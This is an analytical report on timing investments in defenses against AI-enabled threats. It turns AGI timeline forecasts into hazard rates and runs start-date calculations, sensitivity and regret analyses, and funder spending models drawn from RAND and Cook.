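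A late defense still helps against later attacks, and a new attack is evidence that the rate is higher than the team thought. Suppose the team had based its estimate of 0.1 attacks a year on one attack in ten years, and a second attack comes a year later. Two attacks in 11 years give a rate of about 0.18. At that rate, a year of protection is worth about $35 million, so a team that was still waiting should start.

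A long delay can be expensive even when attacks recur, if they are becoming more frequent. If the attack rate starts at 0.1 per year and doubles every year, postponing the project by a year leaves users unprotected from an expected 0.2 attacks. The delay costs about $39 million after discounting and saves about $9 million.

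## What changes when nobody knows how soon the threat will come?

Forecasts of advanced AI imply hazard rates from less than 0.02 to more than 0.9 a year. A team that takes both ends of that range seriously can't plan on a single rate. In the illustrative example, even a fairly small chance of the fast case makes starting now the better choice.

### Forecasts decades apart

The shortest recent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, which is roughly when an AI company would rather keep only its automated researchers than employ the best human team without AI. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately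 slows development by much. A team that saw a 25% chance of a slowdown that ruled out such AI before 2028 would lower the second forecast to between 26% and 49%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, reports much longer timelines. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, gave a median year of 2047.

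Forecasts on the site Metaculus fall between the two. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that early in the year its users estimated a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, forecast a different event, the arrival of an AI system that could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. In *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026), he put the chance at 60% or more by the end of 2028. He put it at 30% by 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*.

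The table converts these forecasts into yearly rates, counting to the end of each named year. The panel's percentages account for its 20% chance that AGI does not arrive before 2100. They are approximate because they combine the medians of two questions.

| Forecast | Event | Probability | Implied yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 | 0.38 to 0.92 |
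| Clark, May 2026 | AI that could build its own successor | 30% by 2027, 60% by 2028 | 0.21, then 0.56 |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | AGI, by the site's own criteria | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 | 0.07, then 0.10 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AGI, as the panel defines it | 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 | 0.016, rising to 0.027 |

Different definitions don't explain the gap between the first and last rows. Matching top experts is harder than beating 90% of professionals, yet Lifland and his colleagues expect the harder milestone decades earlier. The panel's cost limit and its requirement that a majority agree might account for a few years.

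Recent results favor the faster forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that most groups, including AI experts, had underestimated it, superforecasters and the general public most of all. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments they predicted for six months ahead tended to take six to 18 months.

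In the panel's own survey, for example, the median expert expected the longest METR time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

Faster progress on tests over 18 months doesn't show when AI will outperform people in every office job. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, found that all five groups of forecasters it covered had shortened their estimates and that none seemed especially reliable. The evidence justifies giving the fast forecasts substantial weight without dismissing the slow ones.

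These forecasts are also about when a capability will arrive, and an attack may come before or after that. A wave of attacks on shared code could come before AGI, but other threats may become possible only once AI can improve itself. Suppose a threat of the second kind strikes at a rate of 0.5 a year once the capability in Clark's forecast arrives. The hazard rate would then be zero in May 2026, about 0.11 at the end of 2027 and about 0.23 at the end of 2028. A team facing that threat should use a rising rate in the start rule.

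### Two scenarios at once

Suppose the team in the illustrative example can't tell which of two scenarios it is in. In the fast scenario, the hazard rate is 0.5 a year, within the range implied by Lifland and his colleagues' forecast. In the slow scenario, it is 0.02 a year, close to the panel's rate. All other inputs stay the same.

If p is the team's credence (degree of belief) in the fast scenario, the value of starting at time s is

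V(s) = p · V_fast(s) + (1 − p) · V_slow(s)

If the slow scenario were certain, the team should wait about nine and a half months, which gains $5.5 million over starting today. If the fast scenario were certain, the team should start at once, and the same wait would lose about $40 million.

A short delay initially gains $19.9 million a year in the slow scenario and loses $47.4 million a year in the fast one. The expected gain and loss are equal when p, the probability of the fast scenario, is 19.9/(19.9 + 47.4), or about 30%. If p is higher than that, the team should start now, even if it thinks the slow scenario is more than twice as likely as the fast one.

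| Credence in the fast scenario | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9.5 months |
| 10% | 4.6 months |
| 20% | 1.8 months |
| 30% | None |

Even 10% credence halves the best wait. For a simpler calculation, a team can average the two hazard rates and use the result in the rule for a constant rate. This puts the threshold for starting now at 24% credence instead of 30%, which is close enough for a decision about the next few weeks. The shortcut is less accurate for longer delays because the average rate changes over time.

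### Why the median date misleads

At 30% credence in the fast scenario, the median date for the threat is almost 17 years away. A team that planned to finish just before that date would have a 50% chance of finishing too late. That plan would be worth about $12 million, compared with $70 million for starting today.

Few teams would plan that literally. A more likely mistake is to use a constant hazard rate of about 0.04 a year, which gives the same median. Under the start rule, that rate means waiting almost six months, although starting now is best. The median date gives little information about the risk in the next two years, when most of the attacks in the fast scenario would come.

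The panel's median of 2050 is easy to misread in a similar way. It leaves out the chance that AGI does not arrive this century. With that chance included, the panel's probability of AGI reaches 50% only around 2057. The same answers also imply a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, which readers can't infer from either date.

A forecaster's median date can also move by more than the length of a project. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes two such changes within three months, both in forecasts of when an "automated coder" will arrive. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

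The next large change came with less warning. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. From this, the forecasters inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the fastest of their August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

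METR would not have been surprised by an overall pace from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, so the new forecast depends on a very uncertain measurement. A team that had based its start date on the August median would have had to change it in November, and might have to change it again.

### A year without an attack

Each quiet month is evidence for the slow scenario, because an attack would probably have come sooner in the fast one. After t years without an attack, the credence in the fast scenario is

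p · exp(−0.5t) / [p · exp(−0.5t) + (1 − p) · exp(−0.02t)]

A 30% credence in the scenario with the higher hazard rate falls to 21% after one year without the threat arriving, and to 14% after two. The average hazard rate therefore falls from 0.16 to 0.12 and then to 0.09, although the rate within each scenario never changes.

Brendan Halstead's August forecast has the same shape. He gave the automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035, according to the AI Futures Project. Those figures imply an arrival rate of about 0.27 a year until 2030 and 0.14 a year from then until 2035. If the automated coder hasn't arrived by 2030, it has probably been delayed by something that slowed progress, and it may take much longer.

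Slower progress can leave forecasters less certain. In comments at the AI Futures Project, a reader asked whether another year of data would narrow the forecast. The reply was that it should on average, but signs of longer timelines might widen the forecast by spreading the probability over more years.

After a quiet year, starting the project is better than waiting longer, even though belief in the threat has fallen to 21%. That would be too low if the project still cost $10 million, since starting at that price requires 30%. But by then the project would cost $1 million, so further waiting could save little and would lose more than $16 million a year overall.

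The formula also assumes that the fast scenario is already under way. If attacks become possible only when someone releases a model next autumn, a spring without attacks is almost no evidence about what will happen afterwards. If an attack by now would have been very unlikely even in the fast scenario, the absence of one should hardly change a team's credence in that scenario.

### What better forecasts are worth

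A defensive team might wait to learn which scenario it is in, just as the firm in Pindyck's factory example might wait for information. At 30% credence, learning this today would be worth about $3.8 million, or 5% of the project's value. The whole gain comes from the slow scenario, in which the team could wait for lower prices, because in the fast scenario it would start now anyway.

Knowing how soon the threat will come is worth less the longer the team waits to find out, because it stays unprotected in the meantime. Waiting for a perfect answer is better than starting now only if the answer comes within about three months. The AI Futures Project updates its forecasts roughly once a quarter, and none of those updates will be a perfect answer.

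Ordinary forecasting work is worth much less. Suppose a study would move the team's credence from 30% to either 20% or 40%, with both equally likely. At 40%, the team would still start now. At 20%, it would wait a little under two months and gain about $440,000. The study is therefore worth about $220,000 before subtracting its cost.

An older model shows the same pattern for a single funder trying to reduce the risk from AGI. In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) assumed the funder was unsure whether the median arrival date for AGI was 2027 or 2039 (the Metaculus forecast at the time). Cook calculated the best spending plan for each way of dividing credence between the two dates, and measured a plan's value as the probability that AGI goes well, discounted for time.

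When a funder went from near certainty in the later date to near certainty in the earlier one, and changed the spending plan to match, that value rose by 40%. Correcting the opposite mistake raised it by 20%. Changing credence by less than ten percentage points raised it little or not at all, especially when the funder began with roughly equal credence in both dates.

These percentages depend on Cook's guesses about how hard the problem is, how quickly extra spending loses its effect, and how fast the funder's money grows. He had less confidence in them than in his earlier results on spending. It is also unclear which mistake is worse, because he reports the larger gain from correcting overconfidence in the later date in his summary, but from correcting overconfidence in the earlier date in his discussion. It is safer to conclude that correcting a confident error can matter a great deal and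 that small adjustments rarely do. A team should therefore spend little on refining a 40% credence, and more on checking a belief that the threat is certainly near or far.

### Waiting for a warning sign

The team could also wait to start until a warning appears, such as a first small attack or a new model that passes a test for dangerous capabilities. It would then build quickly with cheap AI, and if no warning came, it would spend nothing.

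Suppose the later build is free, which is the assumption most favorable to the warning plan. With the original hazard rate of 0.1, starting now costs $10 million and has an expected benefit of $123.7 million, for a net value of $113.7 million. The warning plan saves the $10 million but loses the benefit whenever the warning comes too late. It beats starting now only if the warning comes in time in more than 113.7/123.7, or about 92%, of the cases that an immediate start would have covered. In general, the required share is 1 − C/B, where C is the cost of starting now and B is its expected benefit.

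A warning comes in time only if it precedes the attack by at least the build time, which is six months here. If lead times followed an exponential distribution, with many short leads and a few very long ones, the average lead would have to be about six years for 92% of warnings to come at least six months ahead. But the gap between the leading closed models and open-weight models of similar cyber ability has recently been four to seven months, and the PHP foundation had days of warning.

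When the project is expensive, a smaller share of warnings needs to come in time for the warning plan to beat starting now. If the same protection cost $100 million, that share would be only 19%. But waiting 13 months and then starting, with or without a warning, would be worth much more than starting now, and the warning plan would need about 79% of warnings to come in time to beat waiting.

Warnings are also hard to recognize. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic is about as clear a warning as forecasters have had, yet its range is wide. A team that took it as the signal to start a six-month build in November 2026 would have its defense ready in May 2027. Lifland and colleagues list several forecasts of when the superhuman AI researcher will arrive. The main model, restricted to runs that match the recent speed-up, has a median of February 2027. The simpler methods give dates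 from July 2027 to mid-2028. The defense would be ready before most of these dates but not before the earliest.

A public warning, sometimes called a fire alarm, reaches every other team on the same day. The rush for AI labor would push up prices, as it would during an attack, so a project that starts after the warning is unlikely to be cheap, let alone free.

### Paying for the slow parts first

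A team can pay now for only the parts of the project that take longest, and pay for the rest later.

Suppose preparation takes four months and costs $2 million of the example's $10 million. In that time, the team lists the most important libraries, writes tests, books expert reviewers and agrees with maintainers on how they will receive repairs. The other $8 million pays for AI labor to make the repairs, which takes two months. The price of AI labor falls tenfold a year, while the cost of preparation stays the same. The table compares three plans at 30% credence in the fast scenario.

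| Plan | Total cost if no attack comes first | Defense ready | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for everything today | $10.0 million | Month 6 | $70.1 million |
| Prepare today, buy AI labor in month 4 | $5.7 million | Month 6 | $74.6 million |
| Begin preparing in month 9, buy AI labor in month 13 | $2.7 million | Month 15 | $61.8 million |

Staging the project gains $4.5 million over paying for everything today, which is more than perfect knowledge of the scenario would add to the unstaged project. The defense is ready on the same day either way, so staging doesn't reduce protection. Staging also lowers the credence needed to justify starting now from about 30% to about 7%, so team members can disagree widely about timelines and still agree on what to do this month.

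Before starting, the team should write down what it will do in month 4, with going ahead as the default. In this example, it should buy the AI labor on schedule unless its credence in the fast scenario has fallen below about 6%. Four months without an attack would lower that credence only from 30% to 27%, which is not enough to change the plan. The team should set a specific date because a plan to wait until "models are good enough" has no deadline, so it could keep postponing the second stage while prices fall.

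The team also needs to be able to stop, so it shouldn't sign a contract for the AI labor at the start. If another group turns out to have repaired the same libraries by month 4, the team will have lost $2 million instead of $10 million. Stopping for good makes sense only after a discovery like that. By then the repairs would cost $3.7 million and have an expected benefit of about $86 million, so they would be worth buying even if a trial showed they would work only a tenth as well as the team had hoped.

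Staging has drawbacks. Test suites and agreements go out of date, and the project must pay reviewers while they wait for work. In the slow scenario, delaying the AI labor beyond month 4 would at first save about $4.9 million a year, but keeping reviewers on call at $200,000 a month would use up half of that. Future AI might also do some of the preparation cheaply, so the first stage should include only work that would otherwise delay the finish.

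### Keeping options open at national scale

RAND, a US research organization, makes a similar argument about national strategy. It argues that nobody knows enough about the path to superintelligence to choose the best US strategy now, so the government should spend money to keep several strategies possible. Clark (2026) describes this "Freedom of Action" strategy in *Import AI 473*.

The choice depends on five uncertainties:

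- how soon AI becomes too dangerous to be worth its benefits
- whether people and advanced AI can coexist stably
- whether countries can cooperate to restrain development
- whether one country can gain a decisive lead
- whether technology controls can suppress AI programs at home or in rival countries

Different answers favor very different strategies. RAND describes seven, including relying on markets and rapid development, building superintelligence jointly with China, and a verified global halt. In the worst case, the US would build isolated settlements where some people could survive.

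The recommended spending resembles the first stage of a project. It includes technology for verifying international agreements, ways to see who has large amounts of computing power, regulators with technical expertise, and emergency plans that officials can use immediately. Most of these take years to develop. A government that started working on verification only when it needed a treaty would probably be too late. The spending also includes safety research and help for society to adapt, which would be useful under most of the strategies.

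Other RAND work reaches similar conclusions. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the US should avoid strategic disaster on any path to AGI and maximize its leaders' long-term options. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) recommends "no-regret" steps that suit many strategies. RAND (2026) criticizes the existing wait-and-see approach to AI for failing to strengthen society against shocks, and proposes making resilience the main goal of policy.

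One objection is the price. Clark concludes that keeping these options would be expensive, while current US strategy mostly pursues acceleration. An option that costs $1 billion and has a 5% chance of being needed is worth buying only if it would save more than $20 billion when used. Savings that large are plausible for verification technology, but a government can't assume them for every option on a long list.

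Pursuing some options also makes others harder or impossible. Efforts to dominate AI development could make China less willing to cooperate. A global halt becomes harder to enforce as more groups learn to train dangerous systems, so continuing at full speed may rule it out, even if the aim is to keep options open. If Lifland and his colleagues are right about 2027, there may be no time to build the missing capacities unless development slows first. They call for an industry-wide pause or a substantial slowdown.

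A deeper objection is to weighing costs against expected losses. In *The Strategist's Dilemma*, Cibralic (2026) argues that catastrophic and irreversible risk should limit which strategies are permissible, and that leaders should trade off national interests only within that limit. On this view, an option that leaves too high a chance of catastrophe is unacceptable however much flexibility it preserves.

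A team can apply such a limit to a single project, for example by requiring that the chance of the threat arriving before the defense not exceed 10%. If the team gives the fast scenario a 30% probability, starting the six-month project today leaves a 7% chance that the threat arrives first. To stay within the limit, the team would have to start within about 11 weeks, however fast the price of AI labor was falling.

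## Which inputs change the answer most?

The averted loss and the hazard rate change the best start date most, by nine months or more across their plausible ranges, and both are mostly guesses. The rate at which AI labor gets cheaper is much better measured, but it changes the date by only about two months.

### Changing one input, then two

Each row of the table changes one or two inputs of the illustrative example and keeps the others fixed. The last two columns show how much value a team would lose by starting today or in a year instead of on the best date.

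| Change to the example | Best wait | Lost by starting today | Lost by waiting a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 weeks | $0.3 million | $8.4 million |
| Hazard rate 0.3 | None | None | $33.2 million |
| Hazard rate 0.02 | 9.5 months | $5.5 million | $0.2 million |
| Cost falls 50-fold a year | 10 weeks | $1.9 million | $9.3 million |
| Cost halves each year | None | None | $11.5 million |
| AI share 0.3 | None | None | $13.5 million |
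| Build time 18 months | 10 weeks | $0.7 million | $6.4 million |
| Averted loss $20 million | 13 months | $7.4 million | Under $0.1 million |
| Hazard rate 0.02, cost halves each year | 12 months | $1.6 million | Under $0.1 million |
| Hazard rate 0.02, AI share 0.3 | 4 months | $0.5 million | $1.1 million |
| Hazard rate 0.3, averted loss $20 million | 9 months | $5.3 million | $0.3 million |
| Averted loss $20 million, AI share 0.3 | 11.5 months | $2.0 million | Under $0.1 million |

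Changing two inputs together can have an effect you wouldn't expect from changing either alone. If costs only halve each year, the team should start today. If the hazard rate is 0.02, it should wait nine and a half months. If both are true, it should wait almost a year, because the low hazard rate makes it worth waiting for a lower price, and costs take longer to fall that far.

Published studies of investment timing rarely test for such combinations. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (Kozlova and Yeomans, 2026) reviewed 131 papers and found that 66% varied one input at a time and 22% varied pairs. Only four used a global method, which varies all the inputs together and measures how much each contributes to the spread of results. The review covered only papers that mention sensitivity analysis in their title, abstract or keywords, so sensitivity analysis across the whole field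 is probably weaker.

Changing a model's inputs one at a time can understate how much its answer varies. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes a 1% chance that AI causes human extinction and that spending could remove at most half of that risk. Valuing a life at $10 million, he finds that the best spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade. When he changes one input at a time, the answer never falls below 5%. When he draws all the uncertain inputs at random 10 million times (a Monte Carlo simulation), the best spending averages 8.1% and is zero in 33% of the draws.

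In Jones's model, spending nothing is best when, approximately,

ξ · T · W < 1

Here ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years of spending, and W is the expected value of the lives at stake in the removable risk, measured in years of income. His central values give a product ξTW of 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. Cutting the removable share of the risk from 50% to 20% lowers the product to 1.2, and so does cutting ξ from 0.5 to 0.2. Some spending is still worthwhile after either cut alone. With both cuts, the product falls to 0.48 and the best amount to spend is zero.

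The 33% also depends on the ranges Jones chose, which include risks and levels of effectiveness close to zero. His model calculates how much to spend, but a team choosing a start date needs to know when to spend it.

### Break-even values

A break-even value is the value of one input at which the decision changes. HM Treasury, the UK finance ministry, calls this a switching value. In *The Green Book 2026* (2026), its guide to assessing public spending, it asks officials to calculate switching values at least for the option they prefer. In a worked example from HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), a proposal with an initial investment of £2 million stops being worthwhile if that investment rises to about £2.58 million.

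The break-even value is stricter for choosing when to start a project than for deciding whether it is worth doing. The illustrative project is worth doing today at any cost up to $124 million, but starting today is the best choice only if the project costs less than $7.6 million.

The next table ranks the inputs by how far the best wait moves across a plausible range.

| Input | Range tried | Best wait across the range | Start now if the input is | Basis of the range |
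|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averted loss | $20 million to $2 billion | 13 months to none | Above $264 million | Guess |
| Hazard rate | 0.02 to 0.5 a year | 9.5 months to none | Above 0.14 | Guess, with forecasts as a guide |
| Cost today | $5 million to $20 million | None to 5 months | Below $7.6 million | Quotes, with judgment about scope |
| Yearly fall in AI prices | 1.7-fold to 13-fold | None to 8 weeks | Below 5.5-fold | Measured past prices |
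| AI share | 0.3 to 1 | None to 6 weeks | Below 0.74 | Budget breakdown |
| Build time | 3 to 18 months | 5 to 10 weeks | No value is enough | Records of similar projects |
| Discount rate | 0.015 to 0.10 a year | 5.6 to 7.3 weeks | No value is enough | Choice |

The ranking depends on the range assumed for each input. If a team knew its averted loss to within a factor of two, the best wait would vary by only five months, and the hazard rate would rank first. Build time would matter more if the hazard rate were rising.

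Waiting and starting now break even when AI prices fall 5.5-fold a year, which is within the range of measured declines. A team that always switches to the cheapest adequate model should therefore usually wait a short time, while a team tied to one supplier should start now. The 4.7-fold fall that Gundlach and colleagues estimated for software repair slightly favors starting now, but the estimate is too uncertain to decide between the two.

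Fortunately, little depends on settling it. Even if prices fell 13-fold a year, starting today would lose only about $600,000.

The discount rate matters even less to the start date. The UK government discounts most costs and benefits at 3.5% a year for the first 30 years, and effects on life and health at 1.5%. The 3.5% rate includes 1.0% for catastrophic risk, according to HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*. A team defending against such a catastrophe has already counted that risk in the hazard rate, so it should use about 2.5%. In the example, this moves the best start date by less than two days.

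The two most uncertain inputs enter the start rule mainly through their product, λ · qL, which is the expected loss the defense would avert in a year. With a constant hazard rate, starting now is best if

λ · qL/C ≥ (a · g + λ + r) · exp((λ + r)D)

In the example, the right side is about 2.6, so the team should start now if the defense would avert an expected yearly loss of at least 2.6 times the project's cost. It would avert only 2.0 times the cost ($20 million a year against $10 million), so the team should wait. The threshold would drop to 1.3 if AI prices fell only threefold a year, or to 0.9 if they fell tenfold but AI labor made up only 30% of the budget. In either case, the team should start now.

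A team only has to agree on the product of the hazard rate and the averted loss, which is easier than agreeing on each separately. One member may expect a rare but very costly attack, and another a more frequent but less costly one. If both estimates imply an expected averted loss of $40 million a year, they can agree to start.

### The cost of starting too early or too late

Waiting can never save more than the project costs. In the example, that is $10 million, and the team would save all of it only if the work became free. But a long delay puts $124 million of expected benefit at risk. This is why the best wait gains so little, while waiting a full year loses more than $8 million.

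The $10 million limit on the gain from waiting holds only if waiting does nothing except lower the cost. The gain could be larger if a later model could find flaws that today's models miss, or finish the build sooner than a team starting today.

If the project's benefit is much smaller, starting too early becomes a more expensive mistake than starting too late. Suppose the defense would avert $20 million instead of $200 million. Starting today would still be worthwhile, with a net value of about $2.4 million. But waiting 13 months would raise that to $9.8 million, because the project would then cost about $760,000. Waiting exactly a year would yield only about $30,000 less than waiting 13 months.

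A timing calculation is therefore most useful when the expected benefit is only a few times the cost and AI labor makes up most of the budget. With the example's other inputs unchanged, choosing the best date raises the project's value by 64% if the benefit is twice the cost and by 9% if it is five times the cost. Above 16.4 times the cost, there is no gain, so the team can start without doing the calculation.

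A ratio this high can be used to compare start dates but shouldn't be used to reject a project. HM Treasury warns officials against rejecting proposals because their benefit-cost ratio falls below a set figure, since some benefits have no monetary estimate. It limits such ratios to comparing different ways of meeting the same objective, and starting one project on different dates is such a comparison.

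The calculation may also apply to more projects than their budgets suggest. HM Treasury tells officials to use their past forecasting errors to correct for "optimism bias", the tendency to underestimate costs and delays and overestimate benefits. Suppose the illustrative project really costs $15 million, takes a year and averts $150 million. Each correction favors a longer wait, and together they extend the best wait from six weeks to about five and a half months. Starting today would then lose $4.4 million, about 6% of the project's maximum value.

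### When money or staff are scarce

The calculation so far counts each dollar spent on the project as one dollar of cost, but a team with a fixed budget gives up whatever else that money could have done. If each dollar could do five dollars' worth of good elsewhere, the $10 million project effectively costs $50 million, and the best wait grows from six weeks to about ten months.

This assumes the alternative stays as good. If it were available for only the next three months, the money would count at face value after that, and the team should start the project then. A gradual decline matters less. If the alternative lost half its value each year, the best wait would shorten only to about eight and a half months.

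Unlike scarce money, scarce staff add no reason to wait, because their time doesn't get cheaper. Suppose a $10 million budget is 30% AI labor and 70% expert staff. If all the money is scarce enough that each dollar counts as five, the best wait is about five months. If only the staff are scarce, their $7 million counts as $35 million, but waiting saves none of it, so the team should start now.

A shortage of experts can determine whether the project is worth doing at all. It also justifies a delay if the experts will soon be available or if AI is likely to take over their work. Even if the experts are already on salary, assigning them to the project takes them away from other work. HM Treasury tells officials to ignore money already spent, but to consider the next best use of resources they have already paid for.

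### A plan that works across many cases

A team that doesn't trust any one set of inputs can compare plans by their regret, which is how much less value a plan yields than the best plan for the same inputs. The last two columns of the first table list the regret for two plans. A plan with low regret in every case is a reasonable choice even if the team can't agree on how likely each case is.

A full analysis would test all the inputs together. Kozlova and Yeomans recommend Monte Carlo simulation, but they also describe a simpler design that tries every combination of a few chosen values. With two values for each of three inputs, there are eight cases to calculate:

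- a hazard rate of 0.02 or 0.3 a year
- an averted loss of $20 million or $200 million
- an AI share of 0.3 or 1

In all eight cases, the price of AI labor falls tenfold a year and the other inputs are the same as in the example. The cases are biased toward waiting because they leave out larger losses and rising hazard rates, both of which would favor starting early.

| Plan | Largest regret | Average regret |
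|---|---|---|
| Start today | $9.2 million | $3.3 million |
| Start in eight weeks | $6.2 million | $3.3 million |
| Start in six months | $19.8 million | $5.1 million |
| Start in one year | $37.6 million | $9.4 million |
| Never start | $133.9 million | $48.0 million |

Starting in eight weeks has the smallest maximum regret. Starting today does almost exactly as well on average, and its worst case is a rare, small threat that the team could have handled much more cheaply by waiting. For the two later start dates, the worst case is a likely, large threat and a project whose budget goes mostly to staff, so waiting loses a lot of protection and saves little money.

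Averaging the eight cases equally also assumes they are equally likely. The largest regret doesn't require probabilities, but it depends on which extreme cases the team includes. If the team ruled out the $20 million averted loss, the largest regret would be $5.5 million for starting today and still $6.2 million for starting in eight weeks, so starting today would become the better plan.

The best start date varies far more across the eight cases than the choice of plan does. It ranges from today to 21 months from now, and in one case the project is never worth doing. *sensobol* (2021), which presents software for global sensitivity analysis, suggests that some analysts avoid the method because it can reveal so much uncertainty that a model seems useless for policy. The eight cases make a single best date look unreliable, but they still support starting within about two months over waiting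 a year. "Within about two months" is also a more suitable estimate than "six weeks", because HM Treasury cautions that estimating the probabilities for a real options analysis can make its results look more accurate than they are.

Other measures of a robust plan can give different answers. *Robustness Metrics* notes that in several recent studies, different measures ranked the same options differently. It suggests choosing a measure based on whether absolute results or regret matter more to the decision, and on how much risk the decision-maker will accept. A team that wanted the best worst-case net value across the eight cases would never start, because in two of them the project costs more today than it is worth, and in one of those it always will.

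That cautious-looking rule would leave users unprotected if the threat turned out to be large and likely. If the team also counted the damage from an attack, that threat would be its worst case, and it would start today under the same rule. A worst-case test for a defensive project should include the harm the defense is meant to prevent.

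## How should a funder divide its money between now and later?

A funder with many possible projects has to decide how much to spend each year. The start rule doesn't cover this decision, because it treats a project as one purchase with a fixed benefit. A funder usually picks its best projects first, so each additional dollar it spends in the same year does less good. That is a reason to spread spending over time, and to spend something now even when AI labor is getting cheaper quickly.

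### A budget and two dates

Suppose a funder can spend money today or save it for a single later date. Work funded today will help whether the threat comes early or late. Each dollar saved will buy ten times as much work, because AI labor will be cheaper, but that work will help only if the threat comes late. The funder thinks the threat is equally likely to come early or late.

If it spends a share x of its budget now, it will have x units of work in place against an early threat, and x + 10(1 − x), or 10 − 9x, units against a late one. The expected benefit is

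½ · f(x) + ½ · f(10 − 9x)

Here f is the benefit from a given total amount of work. If every unit of work does equal good, the funder should save everything. If the benefit grows with the square root of the work, doubling the work raises the benefit by 41%, and the funder should spend 11% of its money now. If the benefit grows with the logarithm of the work, each doubling adds the same amount, so the first units are worth far more than later ones and the funder should spend 56% now.

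| Work that a saved dollar buys, compared with today | Best share to spend now, square-root returns | Best share to spend now, logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 100% | 100% |
| 3 times | 50% | 75% |
| 5 times | 25% | 63% |
| 10 times | 11% | 56% |
| 100 times | 1% | 51% |

If saving only doubles what money buys, the funder should spend everything now in both cases. Saving makes sense only if the growth in what each dollar buys, expressed as a multiple, is greater than 1 when multiplied by the chance that the threat comes late. If that chance is 50%, the multiple has to be above 2, however fast returns diminish.

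Cheaper AI labor alone may not reach that multiple. If AI accounts for 30% of a project's costs, even free AI would let the same money buy only about 1.4 times as much work. A larger multiple would have to come from AI taking over human work, or from investment gains on the money saved for later.

How fast returns diminish matters as much as the price trend. With logarithmic returns, raising the multiple from 10 to 100 lowers the best share to spend now by only five percentage points. Switching from logarithmic to square-root returns at a multiple of 10 lowers it by 44 points.

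A funder also loses substantial benefit if it misjudges the returns. Spending 56% now when returns follow the square root yields 11% less benefit than the best split. If returns are logarithmic, a funder that spends 11% now does no better than by spending everything at once, whereas the best split would have given it as much benefit as a budget two-thirds larger.

### A model of a funder's whole budget

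*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a fuller model. A single funder controls all the money set aside for AI risk by the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with its resources. Each year the funder can buy research or influence, or keep the money invested. Research means knowledge of how to make AGI safe, along with the people who have that knowledge. Influence means some control over how companies develop AGI, through personal contacts or policy.

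Money (M), research (R) and influence (I) are stocks that grow or shrink each year. With Cook's own best guesses for the inputs, their yearly rates of change are:

M′ = y·M − x_R − x_I

R′ = x_R^0.3 − 0.03·R

I′ = c · x_I^0.2 · I^0.3 − 0.25·I

The funder spends x_R on research and x_I on influence, and earns a return y on the rest. Cook assumes y starts at 20% a year and declines toward 8.5%. Research goes out of date at 3% a year and influence fades at 25%. The factor c falls over time as other groups compete for influence, until a unit of it costs 50 times what it did in 2015.

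Returns diminish within each year because the exponents are 0.3 for research spending and 0.2 for influence spending. Doubling a year's research spending produces only 23% more research, and doubling a year's influence spending produces 15% more influence. A funder that spreads a sum evenly over ten years gets about five times as much research as one that spends it all in a single year, before accounting for research going out of date. This is one of the main reasons not to save all the money for the end.

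Research and influence combine into preparedness (Z):

Z = [γ · R^0.3 + (1 − γ) · I^0.3]^(1/0.3)

The weight γ is the relative importance of research. Neither stock fully replaces the other, so a funder with plenty of research and little influence should buy influence. The chance that AGI goes well if it arrives at time t is then

Q(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−k·(Z(t) − Z₀)))

This curve is S-shaped. Extra preparedness does little when Z is far below Z₀, a great deal near Z₀, and little again far above it. The constant k sets how steep the middle is. (Cook and Corlouer's appendix leaves out the "1/" in the full version of this formula but includes it in a simpler one.)

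The funder doesn't know when AGI will arrive, so it maximizes the average chance of success over all possible dates:

U = ∫ Q(t) · π(t) · exp(−rt) dt

Here π(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t. The discount rate r is 2% a year, mainly to account for the risk of other catastrophes that would make the work useless.

Finding the best spending schedule is a problem in optimal control, the mathematics of choosing a whole course of action over time. On the best schedule, the last dollar spent on research, the last dollar spent on influence and the last dollar saved are worth the same. If a saved dollar were worth more, the funder should spend less that year. Cook and Corlouer solve the equations numerically and warn that their method doesn't always find the best schedule.

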